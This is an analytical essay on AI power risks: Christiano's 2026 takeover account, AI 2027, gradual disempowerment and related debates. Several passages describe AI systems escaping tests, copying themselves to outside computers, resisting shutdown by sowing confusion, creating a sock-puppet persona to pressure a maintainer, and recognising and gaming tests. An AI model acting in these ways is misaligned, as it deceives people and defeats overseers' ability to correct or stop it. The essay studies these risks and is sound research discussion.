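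Governments can also influence the rules AI models follow. A US executive order limits federal purchases to models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, but Brookings notes that the order's definition of bias includes concepts such as systemic racism and unconscious bias. A government that defines neutrality for every supplier could have more influence over AI's answers than any single owner.

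Outside audits would be a better check than a company's word. OpenAI and Anthropic have built their own tests for political bias, but Brookings found too little public detail to tell whether a company could game them or whether anyone outside had audited them. The industry also had no shared standard.

Auditors also have to test the answers users actually get, which is getting harder as chatbots adapt to each user. Just before the 2026 midterm elections, researchers had 160 people ask ChatGPT about the elections from their own accounts, with and without its memory of past conversations. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) found that memory moved answers slightly towards the user's own party, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. ChatGPT recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote, so most of the difference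 was in emphasis. An auditor using a fresh account would have missed this shift. A secret loyalty would be even harder to find, because the auditor might have to guess the circumstances in which it would appear.

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI systems make testable claims, with technical records of where the information came from. This would help users check an owner's choice of sources, but a record of the sources a model used would not show any that its owner had told it to ignore.

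Competition already gives people some protection. Anyone who distrusts Grok can ask Claude or Gemini, and a disagreement between them is a reason to look further. But rivals can share the same bias, as most of the models in the Washington Post's test did. Customers may also choose whichever chatbot agrees with them, which would give companies a reason to supply one for each side.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, so that a secret loyalty in one company's models could not give anyone control of a whole army. They also want developers to share powerful capabilities with more people, including the people who oversee those developers. Both measures require several developers to have AI nearly as capable as the best. If one company or government used AI to improve its own AI much faster than the rest, it could gain the kind of exclusive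 access that Davidson and colleagues warn about, and competition would no longer protect people.

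## Christiano's 2026 account of how an AI takeover could happen

Paul Christiano thinks that within a year or two, a company could use AI to improve its own AI much faster than its rivals and end up with a system it could not control. He helped introduce RLHF, the method of training chatbots on human ratings. He now runs the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and advises the US government on AI standards. When he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026, he said that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*).

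Christiano set out his argument in three public lectures in Toronto from November 9 to 11, 2026, hosted by Geoffrey Hinton, and in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released on November 16. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes Christiano's definition of a takeover: AI systems would be pursuing goals and would "call the shots" on Earth as people do now, and anyone who tried to stop them, including Donald Trump, would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks many people would probably die, and that a takeover would end human self-determination even if nobody did.

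### From automated research to a takeover

Christiano's argument starts with AI doing AI research. In about a month that autumn, systems from OpenAI and Anthropic produced hundreds of mathematical results, which he argues was more progress than in the previous decade. Scott (2026) reports in *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* that Christiano called this "an extremely alarming warning shot" and asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. He acknowledged that machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on scarce computing power. But machine learning also attracts far more money, and automating it is a major goal for the leading companies. If they succeed, each generation of AI could help build a better one, and AI might go from moderately useful to superhuman within a few months.

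People would then find it hard to judge what they had built. In October, Christiano told reporters, including Scott (2026), that he expects large parts of AI development will soon be "extremely hard" for people to follow, so they will need AI to measure and review other AI (*Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*). Models can already recognise many tests and adjust their behaviour to match what the tester appears to want. A company could therefore have a very capable system with good test results, but no independent way to check whether those results were reliable.

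*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises the path to takeover that Christiano described to Patel. A large group of AI agents gains effective control of the company that made them and copies itself to computers outside. Billions of copies then take over the infrastructure that runs on the internet and finally overthrow the US government. The first stage is based on the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and helped each other through a message board. Christiano says the harm from such incidents has been very small, but that much more powerful systems, trained on a wider range of tasks, might do irreversible harm. Such systems would have a reason to take over if Carlsmith is right that power helps with almost any goal.

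Developers hope to prevent this mainly by having AI systems work out how to align their successors during the rapid progress. Christiano thinks no single existing approach has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Asking AI for the solution also raises again Good's problem of whether people could trust the machine's answer.

### Why slowing down might not work

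Christiano worries that by the time a company sees the danger and tries to stop, someone else might have a copy of its system. A trained model is a file of numbers, and anyone who steals the file and has enough computing power can run it. The methods for building the model can leak even more easily, because an employee can remember the main ideas and take them elsewhere.

He thinks current security would not prevent this. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports him saying that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. They reached internal messages or shared code and had enough access to extract most of the companies' work on algorithms, and a hostile government could presumably do better.

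If the United States then decided that further development was unsafe, after China had obtained the technology, it could either continue with something it considered dangerous or stop while China carried on. Christiano considers this one of the most likely routes to disaster. He says "our brakes are not good enough", and he would slow down now to build better ones.

This part of the argument is persuasive that a company should improve its security before it needs to stop, because the improvements take months. But theft may not make stopping pointless. A thief who got the model would still need very large numbers of chips, which are much harder to steal than files, to run billions of copies or train a successor.

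### Why confusion might be enough

In his second lecture, Christiano said that an AI system resisting a shutdown could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals off against each other. If a government took drastic action against it, the system could also create confusion about what was happening, without having to convince the public that it was harmless. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, quotes him as saying that it would not be clear "to a person on the street" whether AI had caused the problem, or whether a government or a technology company was abusing AI.

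Doubt would help the system by delaying a response. A shutdown on this scale would require many people to agree on what was wrong and act at about the same time, so it would fail if enough of them hesitated. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that five organisations all have to act: the developer, a cloud computing company, a ministry, a court and an allied government. If each is 90% likely to act when the facts are clear, and they decide independently, all five will act 59% of the time. If doubt lowers each figure to 70%, even without anyone coming to believe anything false, all five will act only 17% of the time.

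The public would also have good reasons to doubt what it was told. A leader attempting the kind of AI-enabled coup that Davidson and colleagues describe might seize data centres and announce that a rogue AI had made it necessary. An honest government facing a real rogue AI would make the same announcement. A company whose model had done serious damage might blame hackers, sometimes correctly. An AI system could encourage these existing suspicions and tailor them to each group, for example by warning civil libertarians about a power grab and national security officials about foreign sabotage.

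Something like this has already happened on a small scale, with no AI trying to cause it. Experts disagreed about whether the break-ins of summer 2026 were human error or a tendency of the models, even though Anthropic had complete records. Outsiders also had to take xAI's word about who had changed Grok's instructions. In one of the lectures, Christiano also described a case of deception by an AI agent. During a UK government test, a Claude agent created a false persona to pressure a software maintainer who stood in its way (Field, 2026, *‘Sock puppets’*).

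Christiano made a related point in a 2023 talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*. He said that most people already don't understand how or why most things around them happen, but they can live with this because they trust that somebody does. In the situation he was describing, no human would understand very well what was going on, so no expert could settle the matter for everyone else.

Confusion could also work against the AI. Frightened officials might shut down more systems than necessary, and a company can cut the power to its own data centre without waiting for the public to agree. Causing confusion would be most useful to a system that had already spread to computers with many different owners. Governments could make the tactic less useful by deciding in advance who may order a shutdown and on what evidence.

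### How AI 2027 uses information

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, also begins with a company automating its own research. One of the resulting systems is misaligned. A memo about this leaks to the press, but the evidence is ambiguous and a Chinese competitor is close behind. In one of the scenario's two endings, a committee narrowly votes to continue. The next system gives executives and politicians excellent advice, wins their trust, and uses the race with China to gain more authority, until it no longer needs people and kills nearly all of them with biological weapons. In the other, the company slows down and builds systems whose reasoning people can read.

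The misaligned system in the first ending gains power because important people trust it. Christiano's version would work even if nobody trusted the AI, as long as governments, companies and the public did not trust one another. It requires less skill at persuasion, so the persuasion trials, which found large but short-lived effects on opinion, are weaker evidence against it. But the AI starts in a worse position, because people already know there is an emergency. The advisers in *AI 2027* succeed partly because nobody ever declares an emergency.

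The two accounts are most similar at the point of the leaked memo. Doubt about the evidence and fear of a rival are together enough to keep the project going. This is fiction, so it shows how such a decision might go, not how likely it is.

### The estimates and what they rest on

Christiano gave several probabilities in November 2026, and press reports sometimes ran them together.

| Event | Assumption about AI developers | His estimate |
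|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence within a year | They do not slow down | About one in three |
| Takeover within a year | Whatever he expects them to do | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
| Takeover within a year | Full speed, without precautions that would slow them much | Significantly more than 10% |
| Takeover within three years | They go as fast as possible | "Something like a coin flip" |

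If a takeover within a year would require superintelligence, these figures imply that superintelligence built at full speed would have a more than 30% chance of taking over (10% divided by one in three is 30%, and the full-speed risk is higher than 10%). Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, also attributes to Christiano an estimate of "maybe 20 percent" for the coming year, but this is the chance of a broader outcome in which misalignment stops people from living normally, whether through death, enslavement or collateral damage.

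These numbers are very high, even among people who worry about an AI takeover. Carlsmith first estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI at about 5% by 2070, and later raised it to more than 10%. Christiano sees roughly as much risk of a takeover in a single year. Hinton once suggested a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity within 20 years, and in April 2024 said he actually thought the existential risk was above 50%, according to MIRI.

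AI researchers as a group have given lower figures, though the best-known survey dates from late 2023, before most of the progress that alarms Christiano. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. When the question specified that this outcome would result from an inability to control AI, the median was 10%. The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. Many of these researchers evidently had no settled estimate, and the wording of the question helped to shape their answers.

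Christiano has thought about the subject far longer than most of them, but his numbers are also judgments, because there are no past takeovers from which to calculate a rate. They combine his views on whether AI will automate its own development, how much that would speed things up, whether the resulting systems would be misaligned, and whether they could win. His evidence bears mainly on the first two. A burst of theorems is good evidence of how quickly AI can improve at tasks where a computer can check the answer, but it reveals very little about whether a government could defeat AI.

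Christiano's estimates have also changed a lot. In a 2023 interview with Patel, he gave a 15% chance of extremely powerful AI by 2030 and 40% by 2040. Revising them after surprising progress is sensible, but estimates that have changed this much could change again.

A year without a takeover would be only weak evidence against Christiano's view. An annual risk of 10% implies a 90% chance of no takeover that year, and a risk of 1% implies a 99% chance, so the outcome would favour the lower estimate by only 1.1 to 1. Predictions about the earlier steps, such as when AI research becomes fully automated, will be much better tests.

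Wilkins asks why someone with these beliefs would sit on OpenAI's board instead of trying to stop the company. The obvious answer is that a board member may be able to influence the company's safety decisions. The question is still fair, but the answer doesn't affect whether the estimates are right.

### How fast progress could go

Most of the disagreement about these numbers is about speed. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed it with Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast on November 27, 2026. Patel (2026) says in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that they agreed on more than he expected.

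Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about the chance of a "software-only singularity", in which a company's AI improves rapidly while its stock of chips stays fixed and its real-world data stays roughly fixed. AI finds ways to use both more efficiently, which produces better AI that finds further efficiencies, until the company has made perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance of happening in the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, and that unless companies slow down substantially, misaligned AI will probably be in charge within a couple of years.

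Whether the loop accelerates depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find. Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months. If each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, ten doublings (about a thousandfold improvement) take 27 months. If each takes 20% more time, they take 13 years. The first doubling takes six months in both cases, so early progress is a poor guide to which will happen.

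Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to give the fast version much credence. The mathematical results do not settle the question, because a computer can check a finished proof with little computation, while finding out whether a new training method works may require a long and expensive experiment. Another possibility raised in the debate is that misalignment could slow the loop, because a system that cheats on its research tasks produces findings its developer cannot build on.

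Everyday experience is another source of doubt. In Patel's *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), a reader who uses AI at work all day reports seeing nothing like what Patel describes. Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but he has long argued that today's models are less productive because they lack some basic learning abilities. Kokotajlo expects such weaknesses to disappear fairly quickly once AI does the research. If he is right, we can infer little about 2028 from what people see at work today.

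Erdil's median date for full automation of work is 2040, which is soon by most standards. Both men think that governments need a serious plan even if the lower probability is right, and that governments do not have one.

### Whether AI could take power, and how it would treat people

Fast progress would not by itself put AI in charge. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) takes the break-ins of 2026 seriously but doubts that they foreshadow AI overthrowing governments by force, because seizing "hard power" is much harder than such stories suggest. The usual reply is that governments and armies may by then depend on AI systems. Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the Hugging Face incident, describes a group of rogue agents that first gains control of an AI company and its future models, and could use that dependence to seize military power only later. Steckler's objection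 is strong against a takeover next year, since armies do not change their equipment and command systems that quickly, but it will weaken if they hand more of this work to AI.

Erdil and Kokotajlo's other main disagreement was about how AI would treat people once it far exceeded them in numbers and ability. They discussed whether superintelligent AI would be more like humanity's descendants or like invaders, and whether it would become less nice as it grew more powerful.

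Developers have largely succeeded in making today's models helpful and considerate, which is somewhat reassuring. But the models learned to behave well while people could correct them, and many can tell when they are being tested. A person who is polite to their employer may or may not be kind to people who have no power over them. Even the considerate models in Anthropic's hacking exercises ignored possible harm to outsiders when trying to complete a task.

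Christiano would regret losing control even to AI systems that treated people well, because he counts the loss of self-determination as a harm in itself. Someone who sees AI systems as humanity's descendants might not regret it, since people accept that their children will one day run the world.

### Proposals to slow down

Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is good enough to prevent theft. He describes this as "not training GPT-7, not training bigger, smarter models" while better safeguards are built, and is not asking the companies to abandon AI. He estimates that fixing security would take months, possibly six to 12. He admits that few people share his view, but thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it.

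One difficulty is that other companies would keep working and catch up. Christiano replies that improving algorithms that others can easily steal does not keep the United States ahead for long. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, but he and Kokotajlo agree that American leaders should stop antagonising China now if a global treaty is going to be necessary. Steckler would rather focus on poorly controlled military AI, partly because officials who dismiss talk of a takeover might accept rules against it, and many of those rules would also help prevent a takeover.

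Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, opposes a general pause and proposes regulating the pace of AI development instead. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) sets out a five-part plan for legislation. Leading developers would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and have evaluators working inside their companies. Governments could block risky training. After building a much stronger model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next. The waiting period targets the feedback loop Christiano fears, though it would do little about theft.

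Anthropic has taken some steps on its own, including delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, estimated in December that this delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Smaller-scale research at Anthropic and work at its competitors continue, so a delay by one company mostly changes which company develops those capabilities first.

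David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it to serve its own interests. The charge has some merit, because testing and resident evaluators would cost a small company a larger share of its revenue than they would cost Anthropic, and the firms that help write safety rules tend to know best how to satisfy them. But a compulsory wait would most restrict whichever company had the strongest model, and Anthropic is one of the likeliest to have it. How much the plan would benefit Anthropic depends largely on details that legislators could still change, such as how powerful a model must be before the rules apply and who chooses the evaluators. The charge fits Christiano's proposal less well, since a halt to algorithmic work would give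 every weaker competitor time to catch up.

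## Gradual disempowerment, or losing control without a takeover

Christiano's account requires AI systems that act against the people who built them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could lose control of its future even if no AI system ever did this. Companies, governments and individuals would hand over work and decisions to AI because it did them better or more cheaply. Eventually the economy, the state and culture would no longer depend on people, and would gradually stop serving them. This loss of control is passive, and "disempowerment" here refers to humanity as a whole rather than to individuals, as it does in the study of Claude conversations.

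Kulveit and colleagues think large institutions serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on human work and thought, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. The importance of this dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. If AI replaced human work, institutions would no longer depend on people, and people would also be less able to steer them, since people with no income cannot influence a company by shopping elsewhere.

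Institutions already reward some things that are bad for people, such as products designed to be addictive. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to pursue those rewards more effectively than people do. They published a version of their argument at a leading machine learning conference as a position paper, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which argues for a view and does not report experiments. The case therefore depends on its reasoning and on how well its historical parallels fit.

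### The economy and the state

Companies pay wages because they need workers, and they make what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI could do nearly all work for less, a company that kept its human staff would lose business to competitors that replaced theirs. Income would move from workers to the owners of AI, and a growing share of spending would go on chips, electricity and data centres. People might still be richer than today if the economy grew fast enough. But they would have less say in what it produced, and AI companies might outbid them for land and energy.

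People could keep some influence by owning shares in AI companies. But ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it, and established owners do not always benefit from a new source of wealth. Before the Industrial Revolution, the English aristocracy owned much of the country's land and had excellent political connections, yet a great deal of the new industrial wealth went to other people.

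States have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gave citizens leverage because they could refuse to pay or serve. In gradual disempowerment, AI replaces these people as a side effect of saving money, whereas leaders planning a coup might replace them on purpose. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares the result to "rentier states", which get most of their income from oil and so depend less on their citizens' work.

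Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a government gets 80% of its revenue from people's wages and spending and 20% from companies that run AI. A general strike that halved people's incomes and spending would cost the government about 40% of its revenue, so it would have to negotiate. Twenty years later, people provide 5% and AI companies 95%. The same strike would now cost the government 2.5%. An AI company that provides 30% of the revenue could cost the government twelve times as much by moving its data centres abroad.

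Suppose citizens want higher taxes on AI to pay for schools and pensions, and the company objects. The government has a strong financial reason to side with the company, even if every official is honest and no AI system has political aims. Schools are also harder to justify in the budget, because the pupils will never pay much tax. Each year's decision may look sensible, and the government may keep holding elections.

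The oil states support only part of this. Several Gulf monarchies pay for generous public services while giving citizens little say in government, which fits the prediction that people could be comfortable without being in control. But Norway also has large oil revenues and is a stable democracy, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil. Pensioners also complicate the argument, because most of them do no paid work, yet politicians court them for their votes. A government that faces fair elections needs votes as well as money, so the argument has to explain why elections would stop working. One answer is that the courts, police and election offices that keep elections fair currently employ people who would object to fraud. Another is that voters can punish a government only for what they know about.

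As a remedy, the token tax paper proposes that governments pass a tax on AI use before they lose the incentive to do so. This could backfire, because the tax would make the state more dependent on AI revenue. The tax would protect citizens better if the money went directly to them under rules that a later government would find hard to change.

### Who writes and selects what people read

Until recently, an idea or a custom could spread only if people remembered it and passed it on. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this kept culture loosely tied to human needs. Many harmful beliefs have flourished, but a belief that wiped out its followers could no longer spread. AI can now create, recommend and respond to cultural works, and keep people company while they read, watch or listen. Ideas could therefore spread because they suited AI systems or the businesses running them, and change faster than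 people could judge the effects.

Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google, cite an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of published US news articles. The estimate doesn't measure how many people read those articles or whether an editor checked them, and an AI-written report of a football match may be accurate.

What AI systems select may matter more than how they write, because readers can check a sentence they see but not one that a summary left out. For example, a city might publish a long report on its water supply, and an AI system might turn it into a news article. An assistant combines the article with two others, then condenses the result into a three-sentence answer for a reader. Another writer uses that answer as background for a new article. If each of these four steps keeps 90% of the important qualifications that reach it, about 66% of those in the report remain.

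Human journalists also simplify and make plenty of mistakes, but editors at different newspapers tend to leave out different things, so a reader who compares several can recover some of what is missing. If a few models do most of the summarising, the same qualification could disappear from nearly every account. Marchal and colleagues expect some future AI agents to act as archivists that continually reorganise stores of knowledge, which would affect what later generations could easily find.

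AI systems also learn from text that other AI systems wrote. Suppose a model invents a date for a minor historical event and twenty websites copy it. The next model trains on twenty sources that agree, and a person who tries to check its answer finds the same twenty. The error now looks well supported, although every source copied the same mistake.

Less common views could fade in a similar way. Suppose 10% of the text about some question presents a minority view, and models mention the view half as often as their training text does. Suppose also that half the training text for each new generation of models comes from the previous generation, and the other half from people whose writing matches what they have been reading. The view's share then falls by a quarter with each generation, reaching about 2.4% after five, even though nobody has refuted the view or tried to suppress it.

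Developers can slow this down by keeping older human text, removing copies and checking facts against original records. AI can also help by finding forgotten documents or translating newspapers that few people could read. These benefits depend on someone continuing to produce new evidence. If people read summaries instead of visiting a newspaper's website, the newspaper may lose the income that paid a reporter to attend council meetings, and summaries can't supply what the reporter would have seen there.

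### Harari's argument about shared stories

In *Watch out humans — AI has hacked the operating system of civilisation*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari (2023) gives a more general reason why machines that produce text could affect who holds power. He argues that the unexpected threat from AI is its ability to manipulate and generate language, not physical force.

In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview about his 2024 book *Nexus*, Harari argues that language matters because shared stories, including religions, national histories and ideologies, let people cooperate in very large numbers. For example, a physicist who knows how to build an atom bomb still needs miners, engineers and farmers, and a story that persuades them all to take part. The story need not be true. Printing presses could only spread stories that people had chosen, whereas AI can compose stories and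 choose between them.

Harari does not expect more information to solve the problem. Truth takes work to establish and is often complicated or painful, while fiction is easy to produce and can be as simple and pleasant as its author likes. Societies therefore need universities, newspapers and courts that do the work of finding things out, and ways to correct mistakes made by people in power. AI makes fiction much easier to produce. It also makes some research easier, but it cannot make people want an unwelcome answer.

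At Davos in January 2026, Harari went further and said that AI would take over everything made of words, including law and religion. According to Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he asked what would happen to Judaism, which gives ultimate authority to words in books, when the greatest expert on those books is an AI.

Harari's argument treats expertise as if it were authority. A search engine can already find a verse faster than any rabbi, but no congregation has made a search engine its rabbi. A court's judgment likewise counts because officials and citizens accept the court, not because its judges write better than everyone else. AI could still gain authority gradually if believers and judges got used to asking it first and rarely disagreed with its answers. Harari is more convincing about why that would matter than about whether it will happen.

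Gradual disempowerment does not require an AI that makes its own decisions, like the agent Harari describes. Stories could spread just because they held people's attention or sold something. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the process starts in culture because that is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. It says that social media recommendation algorithms have already shifted elections and eroded trust across whole societies. It cites only one work for this, from 2014, which is weak support for such a large claim.

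On July 1, 2026, the United Nations (2026) released a more careful assessment, the preliminary report of an independent panel of 40 scientists and experts. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) finds that AI can erode the shared reality that public trust and democratic debate require, and names three ways this can happen. In "epistemic erosion", people collectively get worse at telling truth from falsehood. The "liar's dividend" is the benefit dishonest people get from the existence of fakes, as when a politician dismisses a genuine recording as AI-generated. "Synthetic consensus" is AI-generated content that makes the public seem to agree on something when it does not.

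The panel also says that researchers poorly understand how individual conversations with AI add up to effects on society. Existing studies capture single moments rather than change over years. So while there is good evidence that AI can produce convincing fakes and false claims, there is much less evidence that it has made societies worse at working out what is true.

### How each loss weakens the others

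People who were losing influence in one area might use their influence in another to defend themselves. Workers with falling wages could vote for a government that protected jobs, and a government under pressure from companies could appeal to the public. Kulveit and colleagues think these defences could fail together. Companies that profit from replacing people would have a reason to spend some of that money on lobbying and shaping public opinion. If that won them looser rules, they would make more money and could spend more on influence.

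In the example of the state that depends on AI taxes, citizens who want to tax AI more heavily first have to learn how much the companies earn and what the government has promised them. If local newspapers have closed, most people will get this information from assistants that the same companies run. Even without lying, an assistant might make the campaign harder by saying little about the subject because users seldom asked about it. The government would also have less reason to fund public broadcasting or teach people to read a budget.

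Gains in human influence can also spread. A well-informed public can pass laws that protect independent news, which helps keep the public well informed. The links between the economy, the state and culture explain why a loss of influence could spread, but they do not show that people will lose influence faster than they regain it.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh had already questioned the assumption that an existential catastrophe must come from one sudden event. In the usual account, which Kasirzadeh calls "decisive" risk, an extremely capable AI system abruptly causes extinction or an irreversible decline. In "accumulative" risk, many smaller harms weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes permanent collapse.

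In her example, set in 2040, AI-generated fakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, constant surveillance has led people to censor themselves, and criminals can launch attacks from large networks of badly secured household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, riots follow, and people distrust official information too much to cooperate. Governments are too busy with their own crises to respond together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

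Kulveit and colleagues also describe a slow process, but one that doesn't require a final shock or a collapse. The economy could grow and the electricity could stay on the whole time. The warning signs would therefore differ across the three accounts.

| Account | What happens | What completes it | Possible warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive risk | A very capable AI system causes a sudden catastrophe | The catastrophe itself | A model hides its goals or breaks out of a test |
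| Accumulative risk (Kasirzadeh) | Smaller harms make society fragile | A shock from which it cannot recover | Each blackout or market crash takes longer to repair |
| Gradual disempowerment (Kulveit and colleagues) | Institutions need people less and serve them less | No single event | Policy follows citizens' wishes less closely, even in good times |

Testing a model before release might reveal the first sign but would probably miss the other two, because no single model causes them. For decisive risk, Kasirzadeh recommends central oversight of the most advanced AI development. For accumulative risk, she recommends a network of bodies that watch different sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for weaknesses across the whole banking system.

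Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. That is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but a weaker reason to think the survivors could never rebuild, which an existential catastrophe would require. She also considers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She agrees that the complexity is real and calls for better monitoring and simulation. Until those exist, almost any bad news about AI could be taken as a sign of accumulative risk, so the idea needs thresholds set in advance.

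### Whether loyal AI would protect people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions is not enough to keep people from losing out. A company's AI, doing what the company wanted, would help it replace its staff. Even assistants that served ordinary people could each give their user good advice that left everyone worse off once they all followed it.

Suppose a local newspaper costs £500,000 a year to run and has 10,000 readers, who each pay £50 a year but would pay £100 rather than see it close. A reader's loyal AI assistant correctly points out that one subscription will not decide whether the paper survives, and offers a free summary of the news instead. If every reader takes this advice and cancels, the paper closes, and each reader has lost something worth £100 to save £50.

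But loyal assistants could also solve this problem. They could arrange for each reader to subscribe only if enough others did, which would take the reader almost no time. They could explain a complicated bill to voters or warn them that they were losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues' reply is convincing for assistants that only carry out separate requests, but less convincing for assistants that help people act together.

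Even ten million perfectly organised citizens have little to bargain with if the state no longer needs their work or taxes. They can still vote and protest, but this may not be enough. Loyal AI would therefore protect people best if they used it to secure their position while institutions still depended on them.

### Whether voters would notice and act

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might be unable to stop the loss of control even if they noticed it, because the companies and governments that benefited would be gaining power to resist them, while AI gave states more influence over what people thought and did. Competition adds to the problem, because a country that limited AI to protect its citizens might fall behind one that did not. Voters could therefore see the danger and still think they had no choice.

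Voters may also be focused on other problems. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that governments attend to visible crises while slow losses continue. When an industry collapses, the government pays for emergency relief, but nobody deals with the steady decline in people's economic role. In the paper's scenario, representatives keep winning elections but mostly approve what algorithms recommend.

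In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks such accounts leave out most of what societies do. He criticises Kasirzadeh, as well as Kulveit and colleagues, for describing feedback that makes things worse and ignoring feedback that would slow the process, such as people organising, striking, starting political parties and changing their minds about a technology. Borrowing a comparison from the historian Alex Roland, he says that technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it.

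Jedlička adds that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. A rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Fear of losing control to AI could likewise cause a political upheaval long before AI is capable of taking over anyone's role. He calls this a "social singularity". It might lead to sensible limits on AI or to serious conflict, and the outcome could differ between countries.

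This is a strong objection to treating gradual disempowerment as the likely result of leaving current trends alone, since people rarely leave such trends alone for decades. But it does not show that resistance would succeed. Strikes and protests have often worked because employers and governments needed the people taking part, and AI might remove that need. Timing therefore matters a great deal, because citizens have the most power to act in the early years, when AI has replaced few of them and the harm is hardest to see.

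### Why the loss might be permanent

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that disempowerment is permanent only if people lose both meaningful influence and every realistic means of getting it back. If one generation had little influence but its children could regain it, the disempowerment would not be permanent.

Kulveit and colleagues think it could become impossible for people to regain control because they would have lost the means earlier generations used to gain influence. Workers, women and colonised peoples won rights from governments that had excluded them partly because those governments needed their labour, taxes or cooperation in war. A state whose factories, offices and security forces ran on AI could ignore a strike and put down a revolt. People might also no longer understand the systems well enough to run them without AI, so switching it off could mean going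 without food or electricity.

People without bargaining power have sometimes gained protection because those with power came to think they deserved it. Children cannot strike or vote, but many countries have laws against exploiting them. If the AI systems that ran a society cared about human self-government, they might give control back or never accept it. Whether people lose control permanently therefore depends partly on how well developers align AI, though alignment alone may not prevent the gradual loss that comes first.

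Kulveit and colleagues argue that gradual disempowerment could end in human extinction, because people need a large share of the world's resources to live well and might lose the ability to claim it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agrees that people would be unlikely to survive for long. He thinks the problem would remain even if humanity avoided every sudden danger from AI, and he knows of no good solution. But a very rich society could keep everyone alive at little cost, so extinction would require people to lose its goodwill as well as their power over it.

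### Attempts to measure the process

A process without a decisive event is hard to test unless researchers say in advance what they expect to change. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy separately from that of workers and other capital, along with its role in producing culture and making laws. Each figure would need careful interpretation, since AI could write most of a country's laws while elected representatives still decided what the laws should achieve. It could also write very few laws but shape all the advice that representatives received.

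The Claude study tried to measure something related, and Sharma and colleagues connect its results to gradual disempowerment through the workplace. They expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before competing with AI working alone. If those teams are more productive but their human members let the AI make the value judgments, a growing share of important work could reflect values that no person chose. The study did not test this inside companies or compare such work with what people would have produced alone.

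*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a scale of human agency from 0 (none) to 1 (strong influence) as a conceptual shorthand, not a measurement. A single number also wouldn't show how influence is shared, so a society might score well even if ten people controlled every AI system.

A more direct test would compare what citizens want with what governments do, and check whether the gap grows faster where AI replaces more workers or provides more of the tax revenue. Researchers could also test how well people know the truth by asking them, in different places, about well-documented local events, such as a school closure or a court ruling, and recording where they got their answers. If people who relied on AI knew as much as newspaper readers, even after local papers closed, that would be good evidence against the cultural part of the argument.

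## The case against, as made in AI as Normal Technology

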